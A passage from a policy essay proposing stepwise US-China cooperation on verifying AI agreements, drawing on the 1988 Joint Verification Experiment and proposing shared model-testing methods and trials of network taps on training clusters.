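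Both governments would have to run the secretariat together, so either might be able to stop its work. But a two-country body would avoid their disagreement about the role of the United Nations, which *Challenges and Opportunities for US-China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Camp and Bachman, 2025) describes. The body could develop from the group that Godek and Elmgren propose for AI incidents, in which technical officials and company representatives would join subgroups in stages.

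If the countries build the verification hardware together, each can check for sabotage by taking apart a sample of the devices, and a larger sample gives more protection. If someone has sabotaged 5 devices out of 100, dismantling 10 gives a 42% chance of finding at least one of them, and dismantling 30 gives 84%. Network taps are cheap enough to waste in this way, but advanced AI chips aren't. The Open Skies Treaty had a similar safeguard. Bucknall and colleagues note that the country being overflown could inspect the aircraft before the flight or supply its own.

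### The 1988 experiment and a possible first exchange

In 1988, American and Soviet scientists measured each other's nuclear explosions in the Joint Verification Experiment, which grew out of a disagreement about how to measure them. The Americans wanted to bury a cable near the bomb and calculate the size of the explosion from how quickly the shock wave crushed the cable. The Soviets preferred to measure tremors from a distance, which was less intrusive.

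The United States and the Soviet Union tried both methods of measuring yield on one explosion in Nevada in August 1988 and another at Semipalatinsk in September. Each could see how well the other's equipment worked and what it might reveal about the bomb. The rules they agreed on in 1990 allowed both methods. The experiment gave the negotiators measurements to work from, but it didn't create the political will for those rules, since relations were already improving.

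The United States and China could begin with methods and models that neither needs to hide. Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests sharing ways to test whether models can discover new pathogens or evade human control. The two countries could then test the same open-weight models, one from each country, and compare scores. Even this requires some goodwill. *The US and China Begin a Dialogue on AI* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI, which answer to the same government, came close to agreeing earlier in 2026 to stress-test each other's public models, but did not.

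The next step could be a trial on a small cluster in each country, using jointly built network taps and no secret models. The host would do 20 short training runs and toss a coin before each to decide whether to hide extra work in it. The visitors would use the taps to identify which runs contained hidden work. If they were guessing, they would get 15 or more right about 2% of the time, so a score that high would suggest that the taps work.

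The host could also test for leaks by secretly choosing between two model designs for each run. If the visitors could tell from the taps which design it had used, the equipment would be revealing too much. Their failure to tell would be reassuring, but a rival with better software might succeed later.

| Step | What the United States would learn | What China would learn |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange testing methods | Which dangers Chinese testers look for | How American testers look for dangerous abilities |
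| Test the same open-weight models | Whether Chinese tests give similar scores | Whether American scores hold up |
| Trial taps on small clusters | Whether the taps catch hidden work in China, and what they leak at home | Whether the taps catch hidden work in America, and what they leak at home |

This would tell both governments whether the equipment worked and how much it revealed, but not whether either country was secretly training a forbidden model elsewhere. Bucknall and colleagues consider verification research unusually suitable for rivals to do together. The United States has shared safety technology with an enemy before. In the early 1960s, it gave the Soviet Union basic designs for locks that prevent unauthorised nuclear explosions, because they were simple enough to explain without revealing weapon secrets.

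Scientists could start working on ways to monitor AI before the governments agree on any limit. Daley points to an international group of scientists that spent two decades developing monitoring methods later used in the treaty banning all nuclear tests. AI is moving too fast for that timetable, so he suggests short rounds of testing that could begin in each country separately or through unofficial contacts. Camp and Bachman, who work at Sandia National Laboratories, propose that American national laboratories help run such contacts. Chinese officials might hesitate to send engineers to a laboratory that works on American nuclear weapons, so a university or a third country may be an easier place to begin.
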